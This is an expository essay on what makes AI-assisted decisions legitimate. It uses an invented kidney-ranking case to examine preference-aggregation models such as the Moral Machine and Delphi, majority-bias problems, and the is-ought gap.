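# What makes decisions made with AI assistance legitimate

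## What it means for a decision to be legitimate

In political philosophy, a decision-maker is legitimate when it is entitled to the power it uses. Someone may have the means, skill and good intentions to decide well for other people and still lack the right to do so. Philosophers have mainly studied the legitimacy of states, which tax and imprison people who never individually agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, contemporary scholars tend to find that focus too narrow and also study institutions beyond the nation state. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and firms now use artificial intelligence to help decide matters that affect other people, and researchers have more recently begun to ask what entitles them to do so.

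### AI-assisted decisions

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about people in which an AI system's output shapes the result, whether or not a human signs it off. The person it concerns is the decision subject. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, similarly use "automated decision systems" to include anything that uses machine learning or another computational method to automate all or part of a decision about people. Their examples range from university admissions and employee screening to pre-trial detention. Whether a system is called "AI" matters little. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that a deep neural network and a simple statistical formula raise many of the same moral questions once someone uses them to exercise power (*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) is the fullest short statement of this position).

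AI outputs differ in how much they determine a decision. A doctor may treat a risk estimate as one piece of advice among several. A ranking of applicants has more influence, because staff who work down the list may never reach the bottom. Some systems produce recommendations that an official has the formal power to override but almost never does. The official still signs the form, but anyone who wants to know the reasons for the decision has to look at the system.

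Here is an invented case near that end of the range. A hospital has more patients waiting for a kidney than it has kidneys. It hires a software company, which shows several thousand members of the public pairs of imaginary patients and asks which patient in each pair should come first. They choose, for example, between a younger patient and one who has waited longer, or between a mother of small children and a man with a better medical outlook. The company trains a model on the answers. The model predicts which of any two real patients the public would put first, and uses these predictions to rank the whole waiting list. A transplant committee approves the list each week and has changed it twice in a year.

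The company has built a descriptive model of moral judgement, which predicts what people judge right or wrong, not whether they are correct. One patient is near the bottom of the list. She does not dispute that the company measured public opinion properly, but she asks what right the hospital had to pass her over.

### Correctness, fairness, legality and approval

Her question is different from a complaint that the ranking is mistaken, biased, unlawful or unpopular, though the hospital might hear it as one. Those would be serious complaints, and Stone and Mittelstadt give cases that help distinguish them from her question.

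Correctness is not enough to make a decision legitimate. Suppose Ana has an excellent record as an investor and cares about her friend Ben, who spends on impulse and is drawn to long shots. Ana would make better decisions about Ben's savings than Ben does, but she has no right to make them.

A decision can also be legitimate without being fair. A girl may have the right to choose the family dinner on her birthday, even if her brother goes hungry and feels hard done by. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan similarly separate whether anyone should deploy a software system in a given setting at all from how it treats one group relative to another. A bail algorithm could have the same error rate for every group, and a court still ought not to use it.

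Legality is more closely related to legitimacy, since modern institutions usually get their powers from law, but the two are different. Apartheid South Africa's law against murder was valid under the regime's own rules, and there was an overriding reason to let the state enforce it, but neither fact gave the regime a right to rule the people it governed.

The public approved of Volkswagen and Enron because it mistakenly believed they were upstanding companies, until their misconduct came out.

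Normative legitimacy is a decision-maker's moral right to hold and use power over the people affected. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the public or the people affected, that a decision-maker has a right to decide. Social scientists, often following Max Weber, study the second and call it descriptive legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses this sense because people's willingness to comply and cooperate depends on what they believe. Its main example is social media. The platforms gave vastly more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

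Belief in an authority's legitimacy often goes together with actual entitlement to decide, because people tend to notice when an authority oversteps. Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect the two to diverge more often where AI is involved. People grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of daily life. Computation and large datasets give an impression of objectivity. Many systems are also proprietary, so outsiders can check little about them. Stone and Mittelstadt still see value in perceived legitimacy, because it is a rough guide to normative legitimacy and because a firm that needs public support can come under pressure to behave better.

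*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy topics, and an interactive visualisation displayed them next to predicted support for each policy. In a randomised trial with 181 participants, using the visualisation raised perceived legitimacy, even though every participant encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. The display may only have changed how people felt about decisions they had lost, or it may have given them something they were owed, a view of the experiences behind the other side's position. The result is consistent with both readings, and choosing between them requires a view about normative legitimacy.

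### Who, how and what

Stone and Mittelstadt organise the subject around three questions they take from Lazar about who holds power, how they use it, and what they use it for. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests.

The "what" question is about ends. For the hospital, it is whether the list serves a worthwhile purpose, such as saving lives or relieving the worst need. The "how" question is about the way the committee decides, including whether it treats like cases alike, gives reasons a patient can follow, and lets her challenge the result. Stone and Mittelstadt also put accuracy, efficiency and fairness under this heading. The "who" question is about who is entitled to decide. They ask, for example, why Magistrate Smith sets a defendant's bail rather than Joe.

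Lazar calls the "how" standard procedural legitimacy and the "who" standard proper authority, while Stone and Mittelstadt reserve the word legitimacy for the "who" question. They disagree only about words, since all three hold that good answers to "how" and "what" leave "who" unanswered.

Lazar's reason rests on objections to power itself. When some people can shape the lives of others, the others are less free, the two sides no longer stand as equals, and the community is to that extent not governing itself. These objections apply whatever the power is used for. Good results may outweigh them in a particular case, but on Lazar's account the objections are removed only if the right people hold the power and use it in the right way.

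Stone and Mittelstadt add that "how" and "what" describe features that a power has or ought to have, but don't explain why a particular person should hold a power with those features. Until someone explains that, people can still object to that person holding it. For example, Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, so it does fairly well on "how". But its authority, as Lazar observes in *Lecture I* (2024), comes from Facebook's unilateral decision to create it.

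The other two questions still matter. A strong enough purpose can justify using illegitimate power, as with the murder law. And when power is granted on conditions, a holder who breaks them acts outside the grant and loses the entitlement for that act.

Some philosophers reject the separation. Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reports that Holm takes a version of this view of algorithms, arguing that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithmic procedure for referral decisions. These writers can fairly reply to the case of Ana and Ben that no patient has the special claim to run the kidney queue that Ben has to run his own finances. Since somebody has to allocate the kidneys, they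 can argue that it should be whoever does it best.

The reply weakens the example but does not settle the question. Several hospitals and companies might do the job about equally well, so we cannot choose among them by competence alone. Joe might be as wise about bail as Magistrate Smith, but his rulings would still bind nobody. This gap between competence and authority is easy to miss in the kidney survey, because thousands of people told the company which patients should come first, but nobody asked them whether this hospital, with this company's help, should settle the matter by survey.

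### Whether AI creates a new relation of power

The hospital's obvious answer to the patient is that the law gave it the job of allocating treatment long before it bought any software, and that using the software does not take away its right to do that job.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an employer who may lawfully hire and fire, or an insurer who may lawfully set premiums, does not need a new grant of power each time it changes its methods. But they argue that a new relation of power arises when a new party gains influence over decision subjects or when an existing party's power changes in kind, and that this new relation needs its own legitimation.

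They find both changes in COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe, the firm behind it, gained influence over pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state. Judges began to rely on scores produced by a process they could not fully inspect. Lazar argues that in the past, no individual could affect bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the chief executive of one vendor can affect thousands of cases simply by preferring one definition of fairness to another.

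Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts. A central database would have helped human contact tracers but exposed more about people's private lives. The apps could work well only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had built, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice, though the companies may have struck the right balance.

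The kidney company is in a similar position. It had to decide whom to survey, which facts about the imaginary patients to show, and what to do when respondents disagreed. If it left out how long each patient had waited, waiting time would have no effect on the results. These choices set policy on who gets a kidney, even though they look technical.

Scale also affects legitimacy, even if no outside company is involved. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, acknowledge that AI can be more consistent than people. Whether someone gets a kidney can depend largely on who happens to decide, whereas software can apply one detailed rule to everybody. But the same uniformity can turn scattered wrongs into systematic ones. Some human drivers protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians; if every self-driving car did so, the risk to pedestrians would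 be built into the transport system. Similarly, if one committee with odd priorities ranks the patient low, another hospital might rank her higher, but if all the hospitals buy the same model, she will be near the bottom everywhere. Schuster and Kilov hold that AI operating at a scale that amounts to governing must meet the standards that apply to governing.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes calls for broad public participation in the design and governance of AI, partly on the ground that they answer no real need for legitimation and partly because they duplicate existing institutions. As Stone and Mittelstadt report the argument, AI enters systems that are already coercive and does not make the coercion more pervasive. Courts, for example, detained people before they used the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion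 is the wrong test, because the parties or the kind of power may change even if the amount stays the same.

Stone and Mittelstadt's reply works for COMPAS, but they do not supply the threshold their test needs. Hospitals have always relied on outside suppliers and on scoring formulas that someone else devised, and if every new supplier created a new relation of power, no institution could keep up with the authorisations it needed. A sensible threshold would be choices of policy that the original mandate did not cover. If the hospital's board had set the priorities in public and the company had only written the code, Himmelreich's view would seem right. In the case described, the company made the choices that mattered and the committee hardly ever examined them, so the old entitlement does not obviously cover the new list. The two sides also differ less in practice than they appear to. Himmelreich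 wants administrative and executive bodies to become more democratic, and Stone and Mittelstadt cite Himmelreich with approval when they propose using existing legislatures and regulators to govern these systems.

### The central question

More exactly, the patient is asking whether an accurate description of what people judge to be right entitles anyone to make decisions about her on that basis, and if not, what else the decision-maker needs.

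The hospital's most natural defence is that AI should follow people's own moral judgements, so that the list carries out the public's values instead of the private values of doctors or programmers. This defence faces the is-ought problem, because factual premises alone do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. A different defence appeals to results, holding that whoever makes better decisions about kidneys earns the authority to make them. Those who ground legitimacy in consent would ask whether the patient agreed to let the hospital decide this way and had a real chance to refuse. Others would require a justification that she could not reasonably reject, even if she never actually agreed. On the democratic view, the power to rank her must come from procedures that give everyone subject to it equal influence. On a view centred on accountability, somebody must be able to explain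 the ranking to her, change it if she is right to object, and face consequences if it was indefensible.

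## The view that AI should follow people's own moral judgements

The hospital's first answer to the patient is that the list follows the public's priorities, not those of its doctors or the company's programmers. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have worked on such systems for about a decade and make a serious case for them.

### Why follow the public

The case for this view starts with problems in how people make moral decisions now. A kidney exchange takes patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor and matches them so that the donors can give to one another's patients. An algorithm finds the matches using weights that prioritise some patients over others. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) reports that committees often set these weights ad hoc, in ways that outsiders cannot follow.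 *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in hospitals that run short of beds and ventilators. Written policies leave room for discretion, so clinicians rely on principles that they may not know they hold and that vary between clinicians. A model of public judgements would apply the same priorities whoever was on duty.

Awad and colleagues add that programming a rule forces policymakers to commit to definite answers. They want researchers to state theories of morality precisely enough for a computer to run them, to build better machines and to understand human judgement. This project, which they call computational ethics, covers descriptive theories of what people judge right as well as normative theories of what is right.

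People also overlook relevant facts, get confused when several considerations conflict, and sometimes act out of fear or dislike of a group. Awad and colleagues report that some researchers hope machines can avoid these failings. Pooling many people's answers might also help, if they err in different directions. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggested in a position paper that a system built this way could be morally better than any one person, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". Condorcet's jury theorem gives this idea some support, provided that each person is right more often than not.

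The argument most relevant to legitimacy is that programmers who choose a moral theory to set a machine's priorities have to justify their choice. Freedman and colleagues doubt that they could, since ethicists support many different theories. Asking experts does not solve this problem. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) note that a German national ethics committee could not agree on whether a self-driving car should save its passengers or other road users. They also cite evidence that people who work in the car industry favour passengers more than the general population does.

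Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that we can automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions on particular dilemmas. Philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without settling them, and machines will have to act before they do. On this view, the public can be wrong, but any system will contain somebody's values, and the public's have a better claim to be included than a software vendor's.

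### How to build such a model

The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues shows the whole process on a small scale. They ran it in 2016 and 2017 with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

To choose features, the researchers first asked 100 people to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as a fact to take into account, though the researchers had mentioned it as an example. They named health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 53 times and general health 44 times. The researchers kept only these three features, leaving out the next most common, having dependents, which participants named 18 times.

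They then asked a new group of 289 people to choose between pairs of patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features gave eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Everyone judged every pair, which produced 8,092 answers. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

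Next they fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the answers. It gives every patient a positive score, and the chance that people choose patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.57, the model predicts that people will choose A about 64% of the time.

We can write the same idea as a logistic choice model, in which each fact about a patient adds or subtracts points. Suppose the company in the hospital example finds that its respondents' answers fit a weight of 0.05 for each extra year of expected life and a penalty of 0.8 for past heavy drinking. Patient A would gain ten more years from the kidney than patient B, but A used to drink heavily and B did not. They are otherwise alike. A's score relative to B is

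10 × 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.3

and the model turns that score into a probability:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 1 / 2.35 ≈ 0.43

So it predicts that about 43% of people would choose A. A would need 16 extra years to reach a score of zero, which would mean an even split. The calculation uses 0.8 because that figure reproduces the answers better than other figures do. It doesn't imply that drinking ought to count against anyone.

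The hospital's list sorts patients by score, so B goes above A every time, although 43% of the public would have chosen A. Unlike the prediction, the list treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one. The scores also don't measure how much anyone's life is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, society does not necessarily value the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues checked how much this matters by replacing their scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, and found that the matches hardly changed.

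Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and fitted one set of scores. They were cautious in applying the scores to new cases. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties between equally large solutions. They compared it with the ordinary algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of patients overall, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference fell on patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types, so breaking ties this way changed a great deal for the patients who already had the poorest chances. The hospital in the example goes much further, since it uses the scores to rank everybody.

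Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights. They say that patients, donors, surgeons and other staff would need to help set the weights for a real exchange. They do not say whether the simulated effects count for or against ranking patients this way.

Their method only partly keeps engineers' values out. The respondents proposed the features themselves, which is a real improvement on a committee deciding in private. But the researchers chose to use only three features, to compare ages 30 and 70, and to apply one set of scores to everyone. The judgements were also hasty. Respondents took seven minutes on average to read the instructions and judge 28 pairs, which leaves at most 15 seconds per pair. A model trained on quick answers can smooth out random slips, but it cannot make up for a lack of thought.

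### What happens when people disagree

The best-known collection of such judgements is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing one of two groups. The main results appeared in 2018. The experiment covered nine priorities, such as saving the young or sparing pedestrians, which generated millions of scenarios. Bonnefon and colleagues, who helped to create the site, say they could explore so many only because it went viral and millions of people took part.

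The experiment's purpose was to find out how people judge these dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues think the answers should inform policy, but they write that nobody wants policy to be "driven solely by the preferences of laypersons". They would let public opinion settle a question only where experts reasonably disagree, and only after checking that the apparent consensus does not come from prejudice or the wording of the question. People may answer quite differently if a researcher asks them to imagine being a passenger, being a pedestrian, or not knowing which they will be.

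Noothigattu and colleagues used the same data, 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, to automate the decision. They proposed to learn a model of each voter, combine the individual models into one, and then hold a vote among the modelled voters whenever a car met a new dilemma. They proved that, for the standard models they used, the result need not depend on the voting rule. The option with the highest average score is always at least tied for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so in practice the vote amounts to comparing average scores.

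They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They describe its choice as the one society regards as least catastrophic, which is a descriptive claim, but they go beyond description when they suggest that it could give ethicists some preliminary guidance.

They average the voters' weights to get a single model of society, which can lose a lot of information about what the voters believe. Suppose the kidney company's respondents split evenly over age. Half add 0.8 points for a patient under 40, because the young have had less of their lives. The other half subtract 0.8, because older patients are less likely to survive a long wait. The average is zero, so the model correctly predicts that respondents would split evenly between a young patient and an old one who are otherwise alike. But the list now ranks patients as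 if age were irrelevant, which none of the respondents believes. If the split is 60 to 40 in favour of the young, the average is 0.16, so the younger patient goes first in every pair that differs only in age, and the 40% never get the result they prefer in those cases.

Most disagreements are less complete than that, but averaging still gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this by representing the priorities of the majority and the minority as two arrows. Each arrow's direction shows how the group weighs the various features against each other. The average is an arrow between the two, disproportionately close to the majority's. By this geometry, the minority wins fewer of the disputed cases as the disagreement grows. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of them when the arrows are at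 right angles, about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart, and none when they point in opposite directions.

Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens if people answer strategically. A majority can exaggerate its own views to offset whatever the minority reports. In their model, the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers. This worry seems less pressing for the existing surveys, since people answering questions about imaginary patients have little reason to exaggerate. They would have more reason if they knew that a hospital would act on the results.

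Other methods of combining people's judgements also have drawbacks. A hospital could pick one respondent at random for each decision and follow that person's weights. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But the patient's place would again depend on who happened to decide, which the model was supposed to prevent. Feffer and colleagues would rather have the groups deliberate with each other than rely on an aggregation formula alone.

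### Delphi and judgements in ordinary language

Unlike all these models, Delphi does not need someone to choose the features in advance. A user types a description of an act, and Delphi returns a short judgement such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2021 and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. On examples it had not seen, its judgements matched people's 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period.

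Delphi could handle changes of context that would be awkward to write down as features. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. But nobody can see its priorities by looking at a list of weights. Freedman and colleagues consider this a serious drawback in any moral system, because we want to know why an act is wrong, not just that it is wrong.

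Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model and report that it has biases and gives inconsistent answers. They connect it with an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to work upwards from many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added constraints from above, so that a theory of justice could overrule a widely held belief. Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a first step that covers only the bottom-up part, and they accept that a full system would also need constraints from above.

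*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, disputes that the model is descriptive. It argues that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Delphi has to return an answer even on questions where a survey of moral opinion would record disagreement.

The strength of this objection depends on how people use the output. A researcher who reads Delphi's answers as forecasts, such as "Most of our annotators would call this wrong", is doing descriptive work. But Jiang and colleagues report that one group soon used Delphi's predictions as instructions, to steer software agents towards social norms in text-based games. Similarly, in the kidney case, the company may describe its model as a forecast of public opinion, but the committee approves the list as a decision about who gets treated.

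### Whether people decide the way the models do

The logistic formula assumes that a person adds up the points for each patient and tends to choose the patient with the higher total. Researchers have often built this assumption into their tests. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared methods of predicting Moral Machine answers and found that a neural network could learn a population's overall pattern well. But they tested it on simulated participants whose answers they generated with the same logistic formula. Their results are therefore not evidence that real people choose this way.

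For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier kidney study. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which facts about patients should count, chose between two patients in each of three pairs, and explained their reasons as they went. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

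Some participants did award points, much as in the formula. Others decided on the basis of the fact they thought most important and ignored the rest. Half of the 20 used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a simple sum cannot represent. One saw no difference between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others counted dependents only if they were young. The invented model above gives every extra year of life 0.05 points, whatever else is true of the patient, and many of these people would not recognise that as the way they think.

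A better formula could fix some of this, for example by adding thresholds or by letting the weight of one feature depend on another. More flexible models already predict individual choices fairly well. Keswani and colleagues reply that predicting the answer is not enough, because people want a moral decision-maker to weigh the right things in something like the right way. This matters to the patient in the example, because if the hospital explains her position by citing the model's weights, it may give her a reason that none of the respondents had.

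It is harder to fix a model of someone who is still making up their mind. Four participants changed their views during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. A survey would have recorded only the final choice. The study had only 20 participants, all Americans recruited online, so it cannot show how common any of this is, and people's accounts of their own reasoning may be inaccurate. The study still shows that the simple formula misdescribes some people.

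Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. If a hospital cites the participants' judgements about patients as its authority, it should also consider their views on how far to rely on AI.

In an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. They showed people pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, repeating six of the pairs and changing only the order in which things appeared. They ran the study twice, analysing 19 people the first time and 52 the second. On easy pairs, almost everyone agreed and kept to the same answer. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave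 the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistency. In the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and they wavered more when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues note that a modeller learns most about where a person draws the line from close cases, but people's answers are also least reliable in those cases.

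They then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs. In the second study, two models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, only a little more than the figure of about 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting itself, since models of an artificial respondent that followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

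The size of the hospital's survey offers some protection against inconsistent answers. If thousands of people waver at random, their changes will mostly cancel out, and a large majority will still be clear. A close result is less secure. On one of the repeated pairs, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that so small a margin reveals a real preference. Some respondents may have been indifferent, but the researchers point out that the outcome matters to the patients. They conclude that nobody should set policy on such serious matters using surveys that ask people only once.

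### Correcting for ignorance and bias

Defenders of these models can accept much of this evidence, because they can try to correct the faults in people's judgements before a model copies them. Freedman and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The people making the judgements should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Designers can also leave out features that most people consider irrelevant. If the patient descriptions never mention race, the model cannot learn a preference about race directly.

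This second correction is well justified because it appeals to people's own standards. Many people who are influenced by race or gender reject that influence and would not want a machine to reproduce it. Freedman and colleagues admit that subtler forms of bias can remain, since other features may carry the same information about race or gender.

Awad and colleagues would test a system's results as well as its inputs. In their example, a seemingly reasonable algorithm that gives priority to patients in good general health turns out to disadvantage poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses because they are poor. The designers then revise and retest the rule until the algorithm's principles fit the considered judgements of a representative group of people.

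These corrections work best where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as an error, but people disagree about whether it is an error to consider a patient's past drinking. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done to their own health. Others thought it unfair to hold the past against them, or wanted to know whether they had since had treatment. Better medical information might narrow the disagreement, but people could accept the same facts and still disagree about whether responsibility matters.

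Suppose the kidney company decides that the drinking penalty is a prejudice and removes it. Patient A's score rises from −0.3 to 0.5, the predicted share choosing A rises from 43% to 62%, and A moves ahead of B on the list. The new figure predicts what the respondents would choose if they shared the company's view of drinking, rather than what they would actually choose. The company would have to defend that view on grounds other than the survey.

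## Whether facts about what people think can make a decision legitimate

If the kidney company keeps the drinking penalty instead of removing it, it still needs grounds other than the survey, though this is easier to overlook. Patient B, who never drank heavily, stays ahead of patient A, who did. The hospital might defend the order like this:

1. Most people judge that B should come before A.
2. Therefore the hospital may put B before A.

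Anyone can check the first line by asking more people. The second line is about what the hospital has a right to do, and the first does not mention rights. Someone could therefore think the survey flawless and still deny, without contradiction, that the hospital may act on it.

### The missing premise

David Hume described this kind of jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Moral writers start with ordinary claims about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Readers hardly notice the switch, but Hume thought it was extremely important. He argued that an "ought" claim says something new, so the writer has to explain how it follows from "is" claims, which are entirely different.

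*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies Hume's point to AI. It adopts a modest version from the philosopher Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." Normative claims are about what people ought to or may do. The word "relevantly" excludes logical tricks. For example, "grass is green" entails "either grass is green or everyone ought to lie", but that gives nobody a reason to lie.

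In 1964 John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" with an example about promising. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." By saying this, Jones has promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones has an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Every step seems to be a matter of fact or of what "promise" means.

R. M. Hare replied that the move from the words to the obligation relies on an unstated moral premise. An anthropologist could report that a community treats those words as binding without agreeing that the speaker ought to pay. The "ought" follows only if we accept the rule that people should keep their promises, and accepting that rule is a moral commitment, not an observation. Searle could answer that anyone who uses the word "promise" in earnest has already accepted the rule.

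The hospital gains little whoever is right. Jones is obligated because of something he did, within a practice he knew would bind him. The people who chose between imaginary patients did not commit themselves to anything, and A did not take part. A society could set up a practice that treats survey answers as instructions, as referendum votes are treated now, but then the hospital would have to appeal to that practice and to whatever justifies it.

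Kim and colleagues trace much of the confusion in AI to the word "values", which can mean what people actually prefer or principles that someone can defend. "Many people find deception to be unethical" reports a fact about people's views and doesn't state a norm, as "Lying is unethical" does. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks, but nobody thinks Tay ought to have made those remarks just because the users did.

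Kim and colleagues concede that the argument becomes valid if we add the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. But that premise needs support too, and if its defender cites more facts about people, the same gap remains. Better data does not help either, since somebody has to decide which judgements are biased, and that requires a standard from outside the data.

They propose starting from ethical principles that have their own justification, and using facts about people only to work out what those principles permit. Suppose the hospital adopts the principle that nobody should lose priority because of something beyond their control. Whether heavy drinkers can stop is partly an empirical question, and a trained model might help to answer it. What the model learns from people then does "none of the normative work".

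The proposal is only as strong as its principles, which Kim and colleagues do not try to defend in the paper. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" shows that the hospital needs some normative premise, but not which one.

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, adds that people must supply the normative premise. Rivelli would let officials use a language model to suggest options, but never treat its output as a reason for choosing one. Having a person take the last step is not enough, because Hume's point applies whoever makes the argument, and a committee that goes straight from a poll to a decision also leaves out that premise. Rivelli therefore wants the committee to record a normative argument of its own, which the transplant committee has never given despite approving the list every week.

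### Judgements as evidence of what is right

A bridge premise is a normative premise that connects facts about people's judgements to a conclusion about what may be done. The most modest such premise is that if most people judge something right, it is probably right.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) hold that a moral intuition can support a moral view, and that it does so more strongly if people in different cultures share it and nobody has traced it to prejudice. Further evidence can cancel this support.

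Savulescu and colleagues point out that until recently very large majorities believed that women were subordinate to men. They add that many people, when choosing whom to save in imaginary emergencies, put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. They write that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, however strong, and anyone who agrees is already using a standard other than opinion.

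*Bounded Morality* (2026) gives another reason for caution. People make moral judgements with limited time, information and mental capacity, so a machine that copies their judgements may also copy those limits. The paper recommends expanding AI systems' capacity for moral reasoning instead.

Even if we accept this premise, a survey in which 57% of people would put B first and 43% would put A first is only weak evidence about who should come first, and the hospital has to weigh it against other evidence. If somebody gives a good argument that past drinking should not count, the hospital can't reply that the survey has settled the matter.

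### Whether the origin of a judgement can discredit it

Some philosophers think we can discredit moral judgements by finding out where they come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain these debunking arguments with a story about a pill. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. In the moral case, natural selection, an emotional reflex or an old custom plays the role of the pill.

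Peter Singer, quoted by Savulescu and colleagues, argued that our moral judgements about particular cases probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. He concluded that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments".

The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts. Most people would pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it kills one person. Most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion than cases like the lever. Greene argued that the refusal to push comes from an automatic emotional reaction against using physical force on somebody. He thinks we should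 trust the refusal less because it seems morally irrelevant whether a killer uses his hands or a switch. More generally, he holds that deontological judgements, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their results, are less justified than judgements based on consequences.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that this argument depends on the claim that physical force is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. He argued that the brain scans add no support, because if the claim is true we could discount the refusal without them, and if it is false the argument fails whatever they show. Greene has answered that science still matters, because it can uncover what our judgements respond to, and the moral premise may be one that nobody disputes.

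They are both right about some cases. Suppose the kidney company finds that respondents penalise drinkers more heavily when the description includes a foreign-sounding name. Only a study could have shown this, and almost everyone would agree that names are irrelevant. But if the company finds that the whole penalty comes from disgust, people who think drinkers are responsible for their condition could say that respondents happen to be disgusted by something that matters. The company would have to argue with them about responsibility, and knowing the source of the penalty would not settle that argument.

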